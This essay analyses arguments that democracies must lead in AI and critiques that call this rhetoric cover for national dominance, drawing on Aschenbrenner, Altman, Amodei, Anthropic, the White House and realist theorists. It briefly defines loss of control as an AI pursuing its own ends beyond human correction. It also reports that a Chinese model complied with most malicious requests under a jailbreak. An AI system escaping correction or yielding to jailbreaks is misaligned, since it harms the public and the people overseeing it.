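# Critiques of democratic-values rhetoric as cover for national dominance through AI

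## The claim that democracies must lead in AI

A few companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most of them in the United States and most of the rest in China. Many American officials and technology executives argue that democracies, in practice the United States and its allies, must develop and control the most powerful AI before autocracies do, which is the democratic-lead claim. It usually comes with a race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. But a person can hold one without the other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, states the claim in full but objects to the word "race".

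Advocates of the claim that democracies must lead in AI use it to argue for limits on selling chips to China, for new data centres and power plants, for closer work between AI companies and the military and, in the White House's case, for lighter regulation at home. Critics answer that talk of democratic values gives one nation or bloc an excuse to build AI that favours itself, leaves out people who have no vote there, and makes a dangerous race look like a duty. The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether the speakers are sincere, whether their argument is sound, and whom the resulting policy serves. An executive may both believe the claim and profit from it, for example, whether or not it is true.

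### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of this work far better than people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that his concerns become civilisational at this level of AI.

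Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, could turn a small lead into a large one. Essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread the claim that democracies must lead in AI. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects recursive self-improvement to advance AI from AGI to vastly superhuman systems in about a year.

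A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose terms on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", which is milder and vaguer.

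Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer correct or stop it. The danger does not depend on which country built the system, so it complicates any argument about who should develop advanced AI first. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. They are meant to limit access to compute, the processing power developers need to train and run models.

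### How the claim developed, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner published the most forceful version in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He treats superintelligence as a weapon comparable perhaps only with nuclear arms, and concludes that the United States must win. Dictators who held it could conquer abroad and make their rule permanent at home, while an alliance of democracies with a comfortable lead could afford to be careful. He wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets against Chinese theft, to build their computing clusters at home and not in dictatorships that offer easy money, and to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. (The next essay in the series proposes a state-run project.)

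A month later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the claim in the *Washington Post*. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reports the choice he set out: either the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads its benefits, or authoritarian powers use AI to entrench and extend their rule. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. The threats he listed are more immediate than Aschenbrenner's. In the passages in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he warned that authoritarian governments would closely guard the scientific and medical benefits, force companies to hand over user data, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons, none of which requires superintelligence.

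Altman asked for four things: better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. He offered two different models for the institutions, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and the body that the American government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses. He wanted an American-led coalition to be the basis for the whole plan.

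*Machines of Loving Grace*, published by Amodei in October 2024, proposes a strategy for democracies to lead in AI. Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, and he notes that autocrats use surveillance and propaganda, which AI can improve. He argues that people who want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for that outcome. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

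The coalition would then use that lead to bargain with other countries. Its stick would be military superiority, and its carrot would be a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to a growing group of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up competition with the democracies to receive the same benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei calls the best case an "eternal 1991".

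Aschenbrenner also ends with a bargain, but his offers security to China's regime. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China a deal that included a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs. Amodei wants democracies to set terms partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He hopes that AI no dictator can censor will help dissidents everywhere, and that authoritarian regimes will eventually end.

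The Trump administration published its version in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the contest to the space race and gives the reason for winning it: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan's measures include removing regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, tightening export controls, and exporting American hardware, models and standards as a package.

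The vocabulary had changed, and the words "democracy" and "democratic" appear nowhere in the plan's foreword, introduction or chapter on diplomacy. The White House still opposes autocracy, and wants American diplomats to promote rules that reflect "American values" and to counter "authoritarian influence". But it offers the American package to any country willing to join its AI alliance, whatever that country's form of government. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) on the day of its release. Janet Egan saw the administration's AI deals with Gulf monarchies as an early sign of the new approach. Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers.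 If allies sell China what the United States will not, the White House proposes to respond with tariffs and a rule that extends American export law to goods made abroad.

The companies, meanwhile, kept the older vocabulary. Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026, and a month later Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* restated the entente as a global coalition with conditions for joining. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and coordinate their rules on dangerous models. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs. Countries less like the founders could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This is the most generous form of the claim so far, because it treats the lead as a means to an international order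 that other countries can join and whose rules also bind its members.

### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers sets out the argument as a list. Assembled from their texts at its strongest, it runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. A lead in powerful AI shifts power between states, perhaps decisively.
3. Autocracies that held the lead would use it for repression at home and coercion abroad.
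4. Democracies are accountable, and would use the same power better.
5. A wide lead leaves more room for safety and for bargaining than a close race does.
6. So democracies should secure the lead.

The urgency comes from the first premise, that powerful AI is near. If it were forty years away, nobody would need to settle chip policy this year. Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, the regular relation between the computing power put into a model and its abilities. He writes that these laws have held for over a decade and that another year or two of the same trend would probably be enough to produce powerful AI. As evidence, he cites the progress of models over four years, from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028.

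Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for the second premise. He argues that superintelligence would supply billions of automated researchers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years in AI would then equal a lead of decades in weapons. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and automated factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Amodei similarly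 suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The Gulf War shows that a gap of decades in weapons can decide a battle, but not that a year's lead in AI would open such a gap. That depends on whether recursive self-improvement is fast and whether factories, testing and armies can keep pace with AI research. Aschenbrenner grants that frictions could slow things down, but answers that AI would not need to be godlike to be decisive.

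The third premise describes a specific mechanism, so it is harder to dismiss than a general dislike of the Chinese government. Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, police can look away, generals can plan a coup, and there are only so many informers. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence on human enforcers. Aschenbrenner describes the end point as robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems that assess each citizen for disloyalty. Unlike past dictatorships, this kind might never end. The same mechanism would serve any ruler, including an elected one who wanted to avoid further elections, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

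Aschenbrenner again offers the best version of this claim. He writes that he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so his argument does not claim that Americans have better ones. A free society can discover and reverse its mistakes, while a superintelligent dictatorship might make its mistakes permanent. Amodei adds that democratic institutions need reinforcement before they could be trusted with such power. He would put autonomous weapons under the authority of courts and legislatures, perhaps with an off switch controlled by a judge or legal panel, and ban their domestic use. He would also stop government agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's own. He doubts that AI can safely be left wholly to governments or wholly to companies. On this reading, premise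 4 is the conditional claim that democracies would use the power better if they first bound themselves by law, and little of that legislation exists yet.

Premise 5 is aimed at readers who fear loss of control more than they fear China. Aschenbrenner thinks that developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period, or to move much of their compute from making AI stronger to making it safe. With a two-year lead, he argues, they could "cash in" part of it to do this, but with a two-month lead they would race on because stopping would mean losing. Anthropic makes the similar, more everyday argument that when rivals are level, companies rush out products without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

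Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty, the obvious alternative, would not hold. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained no decisive advantage. If a few months' lead in AI could bring dominance, a secret sprint would be decisive, and each side would expect the other to attempt one. He therefore argues that the lead must come before any agreement, because the lead is the means of enforcing it. Anthropic likewise holds that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the American advantage is large.

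Premise 5 works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner says that it should. In the hopeful scenario of Anthropic's paper, the American lead keeps growing and democracies use the extra time to write rules and press Beijing to cooperate, but no laboratory slows down. The premise also justifies only a lead wide enough for caution and bargaining. The White House's aim of "unchallenged" dominance goes further and needs an additional argument.

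### The evidence in Anthropic's *2028*

Most statements of the claim contain more forecasts than facts. Anthropic's paper is the exception, and each of its main pieces of evidence is relevant to a different premise.

On repression, the company points to Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the authorities have targeted the Uyghurs and other minorities. State security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. China has also exported such tools to other autocratic governments. This is very strong evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI for repression. It is a weaker reason for an American lead, because China built the system without leading at the frontier, and falling further behind would not dismantle it. Anthropic's answer is that frontier models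 will make such surveillance cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. On coercion abroad, the paper cites Chinese hacking of governments and companies, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

The compute comparisons concern whether a lead is attainable. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and Nvidia, the American market leader. The analysis projects that Huawei's total output of processing power will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's output is only part of the American total, since Google and Amazon also make chips. Another study estimates that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

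Yet Anthropic estimates that the best American models were only "at least several months" ahead in May 2026. A country whose chip supplier has one twenty-fifth of its rival's output should be further behind. Anthropic credits the talent of Chinese researchers, but attributes most of the discrepancy to evasion. Smugglers bring chips into China. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also rent banned chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. And Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

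The paper's central estimate, that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes, depends on this diagnosis. Better enforcement would widen the gap quickly if Chinese laboratories keep up mostly through smuggled chips and copied outputs, but less so if they keep up mostly through their own skill. Anthropic argues against the second possibility on the ground that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute, so the side with more chips should also find more of the improvements. It cites executives at Chinese companies who name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. This is some evidence, although people who want to buy more chips have a reason to say so.

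The title's two scenarios depend on whether the United States acts. In the first, American models in 2028 are one to two years ahead, and China matches that year's breakthroughs only in 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington has leverage over Beijing. In the second, enforcement stays weak and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China adopts them faster across its economy and army, and Huawei and Alibaba win customers with second-best but cheap systems, especially in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). To reach the first scenario, Anthropic recommends closing the gaps in export controls, punishing distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. Like Altman's article, the paper describes no third scenario in which both governments agree to go slower.

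Finally, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic adds that a later Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, failed to refuse dangerous requests far more often than American models did. Chinese developers also tend to release their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

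These figures are fair evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, which concerns what a system does on its own, not whether it refuses a harmful request. The first figure also measures publication, and a laboratory can run tests without publishing them. The figures do not show that autocracy itself causes weak safeguards, since young companies that are in a hurry and giving their models away might neglect safety testing under any government.

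### Which premises the critics attack

Scholars of international relations mostly dispute premise 2, that a lead in AI shifts world power. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that the United States or China could hold a lead big enough to spread its values unchallenged for long, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding addresses the same premise in a reply to Anthropic's paper. Critics of American conduct dispute premise 4, that democracies would use the power better. A writer in the American magazine Current Affairs finds Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, given what the American military does. AI safety writers dispute premise 5, arguing that a state in a hurry may lose control of its AI however far ahead it is. The physicist Max Tegmark agrees that AGI is approaching,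 but in *The AGI Entente Delusion* he calls the entente strategy a mistake even by the standard of American national security.

Others accept several of the premises but dispute the step to the conclusion. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Opponents of a national AGI project, a state-funded or state-directed programme to build AGI first, doubt that it would secure the lead, because a rival who expected it to succeed would have strong reason to sabotage it, a danger that Aschenbrenner himself raises. Philosophers who ask what a state owes to non-citizens return to premise 4 and ask to whom a democracy is accountable, since its AI also affects people who cannot vote there. Commentators in the Global South raise the same point on behalf of their own countries, and doubt that receiving benefits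 on another bloc's terms gives them a say in the decision. Chinese officials reject premise 3, the account of how their government would use a lead, and describe the export controls as an attempt to hold their country down.

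## When an appeal to democratic values counts as cover

Critics who call democratic language a cover for national dominance mean that a stated value makes a policy acceptable while another interest explains or shapes it. They can differ over what the speaker believes, and therefore over what they have to prove.

Suppose the head of an American AI company asks Washington, in the name of democracy, to tighten limits on chip sales to China, and the limits would also hold back the company's Chinese competitors. The appeal is a deliberate pretext if the executive does not think democracy is at stake and invokes it only to persuade legislators. It reflects a self-serving belief if the executive is sincere but would have examined the argument much harder had it counted against the company. Whatever the executive believes, the appeal is functional cover if it wins support for controls that serve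 the company's interest rather than democracy's where the two differ.

To show a pretext, a critic needs evidence of what someone privately thought, such as a memo that contradicts a speech, and critics of AI policy seldom have it. A self-serving belief becomes visible only over time, as a speaker's principles keep leading to the conclusion that benefits the speaker. Functional cover is the easiest to investigate, because policies are public. It is also the easiest to allege carelessly, because nearly every policy benefits somebody. A vaccination campaign, for example, benefits the vaccine's manufacturer, but that doesn't make the campaign cover for the company's interests. The critic has to find a point at which the policy serves the interest but doesn't uphold the value used to justify it.

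### Carr, Niebuhr and Morgenthau on sincere self-interest

The classic account of self-serving belief is *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), in which the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr tried to explain why the peace of 1919 had collapsed. Carr criticized the doctrine of the "harmony of interests", which holds that what is good for each is good for all. The doctrine came from laissez-faire economics, and Carr thought it was tenable only if one ignored the weak, who lost out. Universal free trade, for example, suited nineteenth-century Britain, the leading manufacturer, better than it suited countries with new industries.

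Carr also found the doctrine of the harmony of interests in diplomacy. Every country professed a common interest in peace, but satisfied powers wanted to keep the status quo without fighting, while dissatisfied powers wanted to change it without fighting. Domsalla's *The Twenty Years' Crisis Precis*, an American officer's reading notes, collects the relevant passages. Carr writes that privileged groups invoke the doctrine "in perfect sincerity" to justify and maintain their position, and that they present their own interest as a universal one "innocently and unconsciously".

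This is also a step towards functional cover, since Carr cares more about the doctrine's effect than about anyone's honesty. Molloy (2021), in *Theorizing Liberal Orders in Crisis Then and Now*, compares Carr with the German philosopher Max Horkheimer and finds a critique of ideology in both. This kind of critique examines how a belief benefits the people at the top of a social order, which it can do even if everyone who holds it is honest.

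Amodei's entente strategy depends on a harmony of interests, because both the founders and the countries that join later should end up better off. Carr would have looked for countries whose interests it leaves out, such as one that would prefer to buy AI from both sides and take instructions from neither. But in the passages Domsalla selects, he also argues that a new international order could rest on a dominant power if others generally accepted it as tolerant, or at least preferred it to any practicable alternative. He thought the British and Americans had some claim to this role because they had tried to govern by methods other than coercion. An advocate of the entente could cite this argument in its favor, but the argument requires other countries to accept the arrangement, which the leading power cannot decide for them.

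The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had already explained why nations need such language in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), where he called hypocrisy perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation. He argued that a nation claims its citizens' loyalty both as their own particular community and as the bearer of universal values. Few people will make sacrifices for a trade route, so leaders present it as a moral cause, often after convincing themselves that it is one. One of his examples was the Spanish-American War of 1898, which the United States entered to free Cuba and ended by annexing the Philippines.

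Hans Morgenthau argues in *Politics Among Nations* (1978), a founding text of the realist school of international relations, that all nations are tempted to "clothe their own particular aspirations and actions in the moral purposes of the universe", and that few resist for long. He holds that states are subject to moral law, but objects to their claiming to know for certain which side is good. He warns that a country that makes this claim is liable to a crusading frenzy that distorts its judgement and may destroy it. He recommends regarding every nation, including one's own, as pursuing interests defined in terms of power, because only then can one do justice to all of them.

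Morgenthau also observes that statesmen present policies in terms of their philosophical sympathies to gain popular support, and that democratic leaders especially must rouse popular emotion. This complicates the fourth premise of the democratic-lead claim, that democracies are accountable and would use power better. The elections that make leaders accountable also give them a reason to describe national advantage as a moral cause. American officials are therefore likely to use moral language whether or not their policies deserve it.

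### How naming a threat lifts ordinary limits

Securitization theory describes the effects of such language. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that is itself an action, like making a promise. An official who calls a development a security problem thereby claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The official can claim this right because a security problem, for Wæver, is one that could undercut the political order itself, so leaders must deal with it before everything else, including disputes about procurement rules.

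The state and its elites decide what belongs in this category. Wæver compares opposing them to playing against someone who can change the rules at any time, and he sees no easy way to prevent them from using the category for their own purposes. In his 1995 account, something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the book on which E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* bases its account of how issues move from politics into security. The audience now has a say, and the process has three steps, which a guide from E-International Relations sets out in order:

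1. A speaker presents something as an existential threat to a thing worth protecting, such as a state or a way of life. This is only a "securitizing move".
2. The audience that the speaker is addressing accepts the claim.
3. The issue rises above normal politics, and leaders may break procedures that they would otherwise have to follow.

The argument for building data centres faster shows how far AI policy fits the idea of democratic values as cover. Altman took the first step in his 2024 article, which presented authoritarian AI as a threat to a free world and new data centres as part of the answer. Large American building projects ordinarily go through environmental reviews and permit procedures, which give neighbours a chance to object, so the audience that mattered was the officials who could change those procedures. By July 2025 the White House was making a similar argument. Trump's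 foreword to the AI Action Plan calls technological dominance a national security imperative, and the plan proposes new exemptions for data centres from the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects.

The first step fits well. The second fits partly, since Congress, the courts and local residents are also audiences and may disagree with the White House. The third fits least, because agencies adopt such exemptions through published procedures and opponents can sue, which is very different from emergency rule. Scholars of securitization disagree, however, about whether the resulting policy has to be exceptional. The burden of proof does shift. A resident who objects to the noise of gas turbines would normally argue with a developer about noise, but once officials treat the data centre as a matter of national survival, the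 resident has to explain why quiet evenings matter more than national survival.

The threat may still be real. A government can rightly securitize an invasion that is already under way. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, uses "securitization" more narrowly, to mean exaggeration by people with an incentive to exaggerate. His earlier example is cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic cyberwar drew attention away from espionage, which was more common and less dramatic. In AI, he suspects the companies of exaggerating, along with the defence contractors and procurement offices that can cite the threat of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race for superintelligence. The sums involved are large, and he cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centres by 2029.

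Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which another year of rapid progress has made much harder to defend. But his list of beneficiaries does not depend on that forecast. Contractors could profit from fear of Chinese superintelligence even if the fear were justified, so readers who expect AGI soon still have reason to ask who has something to sell.

### Four tests

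Carr, Niebuhr and Morgenthau explain why sincerity settles so little. Four tests rely instead on things an outsider can observe:

1. Who gains from the policy?
2. Does the speaker accept costs when values and advantage part?
3. Does the speaker treat like cases alike?
4. Would the value still support the policy if another democracy led?

Finding out who gains from a policy only identifies the interests that might be behind it. If American AI companies gain from export controls, that is a reason to look closely at the controls and at the companies' lobbying for them. It doesn't show whether the argument for the controls is merely self-serving or is a good argument that also happens to benefit the companies.

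Sacrifices are better evidence of motive. When democratic values and national advantage favor the same policy, nobody can tell which one motivates it. They conflict when, say, a lucrative customer is a dictator, or when a law against mass surveillance would deprive a government of a tool it wants. A speaker who gives up some advantage in such a case shows that democratic values have some influence on the decision. Carr thought such sacrifices were prudent as well as decent. He argued that those who profit most from an order can keep it in the long run only by making concessions to those who profit least.

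Treating like cases alike follows Morgenthau's advice to judge one's own country as one judges others. If warrantless AI surveillance is a mark of autocracy in China, it should also count against an allied monarchy that buys American chips and against an American police department. It is hard to decide which cases are alike. A government may reasonably worry more about a large rival than about a small partner with the same bad laws, because the rival can do more damage abroad. In that case, the government should say that its concern is the rival's power.

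A preference for democracy differs from a preference for one's own country in that it would survive another democracy taking the lead in AI. Suppose the best AI laboratory were in Paris or Tokyo, and the American ones were a year behind. Someone who wants a democracy to lead should be fairly content, and might even favour sending American chips and researchers to help. Someone who wants America to catch up at all costs cares about something other than democracies leading. The White House would not dispute this, since "unchallenged" American dominance is its declared aim. Altman's plan for an American-led coalition is more vulnerable to the charge of using democracy as cover. Amodei's later version of the entente is less vulnerable, at least as written, because its rules would bind every member, including the United States.

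Defenders can answer that the example is unrealistic, since no other democracy has the chips, money and army to lead. That may well be true, but it justifies American leadership only as the one democratic option available, and that justification would end if Europe or Japan caught up. The answer also doesn't settle how much authority the allies should have over the coalition's most powerful AI systems.

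### What the charge cannot prove

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of its source. If a company with a commercial interest in chips argues that China would use AI for repression, its profit motive does not weaken the evidence from Xinjiang. Morgenthau thought motives were a poor guide even to the quality of a policy. As far as Morgenthau could judge, Neville Chamberlain sought peace and the happiness of all concerned, but his appeasement of Hitler helped make the Second World War inevitable. Winston Churchill's motives were narrower and more concerned with personal and national power, yet his policies were better, morally as well as politically.

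A speaker's interest does matter, however, when readers have to take a claim on trust. Readers can check Anthropic's comparison of Chinese and American chip output against other analyses, and its accuracy does not depend on who published it. A chief executive's forecast that powerful AI is a year or two away cannot be checked in the same way, in so far as it draws on unreleased models, and it is reasonable to discount it if the speaker profits from being believed. Much of the democratic-lead claim combines checkable evidence with statements taken on trust, so a critic who has shown an interest still has to say which parts it discredits.

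Mixed motives are also normal. A senator may fear Chinese surveillance, want jobs for the state and enjoy appearing tough. It would be odd to call the fear cover just because the senator also wants the jobs. A useful test is whether the policy would have been different without the other motives, but often nobody knows.

Carr's own career is a warning to critics, because he saw the self-interest in British talk about international order but underestimated what Germany would do to that order. He recommended appeasement, and Peter Wilson observes in *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis* that his harsh verdicts on Western statesmen soon looked ill-judged. *The Myth of the First Great Debate* describes how the writer Norman Angell accused Carr of moral nihilism for treating law, order and peace as particular interests. Angell had a point, since law and peace also protect weak countries, whoever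 recommends them. Carr conceded something similar in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, where he wrote that a thoroughgoing realism leaves no right of moral judgement and no ground for action. Likewise, anyone who accuses the United States of betraying democratic values must think those values worth keeping.

Critics who make this charge can be accused of self-interest too. Chinese officials who call export controls an attempt to hold their country down want the chips, and the companies that object to the controls want to sell them. Lindsay is also suspicious of safety regulation, which he thinks large AI firms favour partly because it burdens smaller competitors. He may be right about some of them. But if a company would be called self-serving whether it supported regulation or opposed it, the accusation fits whatever the company does and is not evidence of anything. The tests avoid this problem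 only if critics say in advance what conduct would count in the speaker's favour, and apply the same standard to Beijing and to themselves.

### The atomic bomb as a hard case

The American project to build an atomic bomb shows how a sincere fear can end in national control. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the refugee physicists who warned Washington the next year were afraid that Hitler would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

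The American treatment of Britain in 1946 comes close to a real trial of the fourth test. Britain was a democracy and an ally. A 1941 British report had helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the two governments had agreed in 1943 to cooperate. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off the exchange of atomic information with all foreign countries, including Britain. Most of the legislators who voted for it did not know about the wartime agreement, which was secret, so Britain could be cut off without anyone intending to betray an ally.

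The record is more mixed on what the United States was willing to give up. The same year, it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its own weapons, but only after a system of control was in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The German threat had arguably served as functional cover, since the project got its money and secrecy because of it and the lasting result was American power. But by 1946 many people sincerely feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a new reason to keep the bomb. The United States had made its promise to Britain before the weapon existed, when it wanted help to build one. Amodei's coalition would promise to share the benefits of powerful AI at a similar stage, before it had the lead that would make keeping the promise a sacrifice.

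## Who promotes the race narrative and what they gain

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the contest between the United States and China for dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger forms of the race narrative are "nearly exclusively promoted in the West". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces this passage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a more pointed version of the claim, that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost the whole story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

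This finding is about who tells the story, not whether China is in fact racing. It also holds only for the strong version, because Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 order to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen calling AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. This is the language of industrial and military rivalry, but it doesn't include the strong version's claim that the first country to build superintelligence wins for good.

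*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the American technology industry used the race narrative to pursue policies it wanted. Liu retold the history for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Her article draws on the same research, and Hashim edits Transformer, so it does not independently confirm the paper. But most of the article's evidence comes from newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, policy submissions and press reports, which are public and easy to check.

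### What the speakers asked for

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon cited China as a reason not to regulate them. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. According to Abiri, his notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

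In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, so it is hard to say how much the warning about China mattered.

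Defence contractors wanted a bigger military market. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes surveillance systems, had called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI and the data company Palantir pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In February 2025, Palantir's technology chief told Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

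OpenAI has invoked competition with China when seeking public money and, later, policy changes. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data.

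Investors could profit as well. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the things he said in his essays that America should build.

The official's remark about a sales pitch comes closest to showing a pretext, but it is only one listener's opinion of Altman's motives. Liu grants that some advocates are sincere. The rest of the evidence shows how closely each speaker's warning matched what the speaker was selling.

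The charge that the race narrative functions as cover fits some requests better than others. Fear of the Chinese army is an obvious reason to want the Pentagon to buy more AI, whoever wins the contract. It is a less direct reason to oppose breaking up Facebook or to let a company use novels without paying the novelists.

### American values in the Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined such arguments in Congress. She analysed six AI oversight hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes to find beliefs about AI that the participants shared. She counted ten of sixteen participants as coming from the technology industry.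 The sixteen doesn't match her total of 21 witnesses, but industry was clearly the largest group on her witness list.

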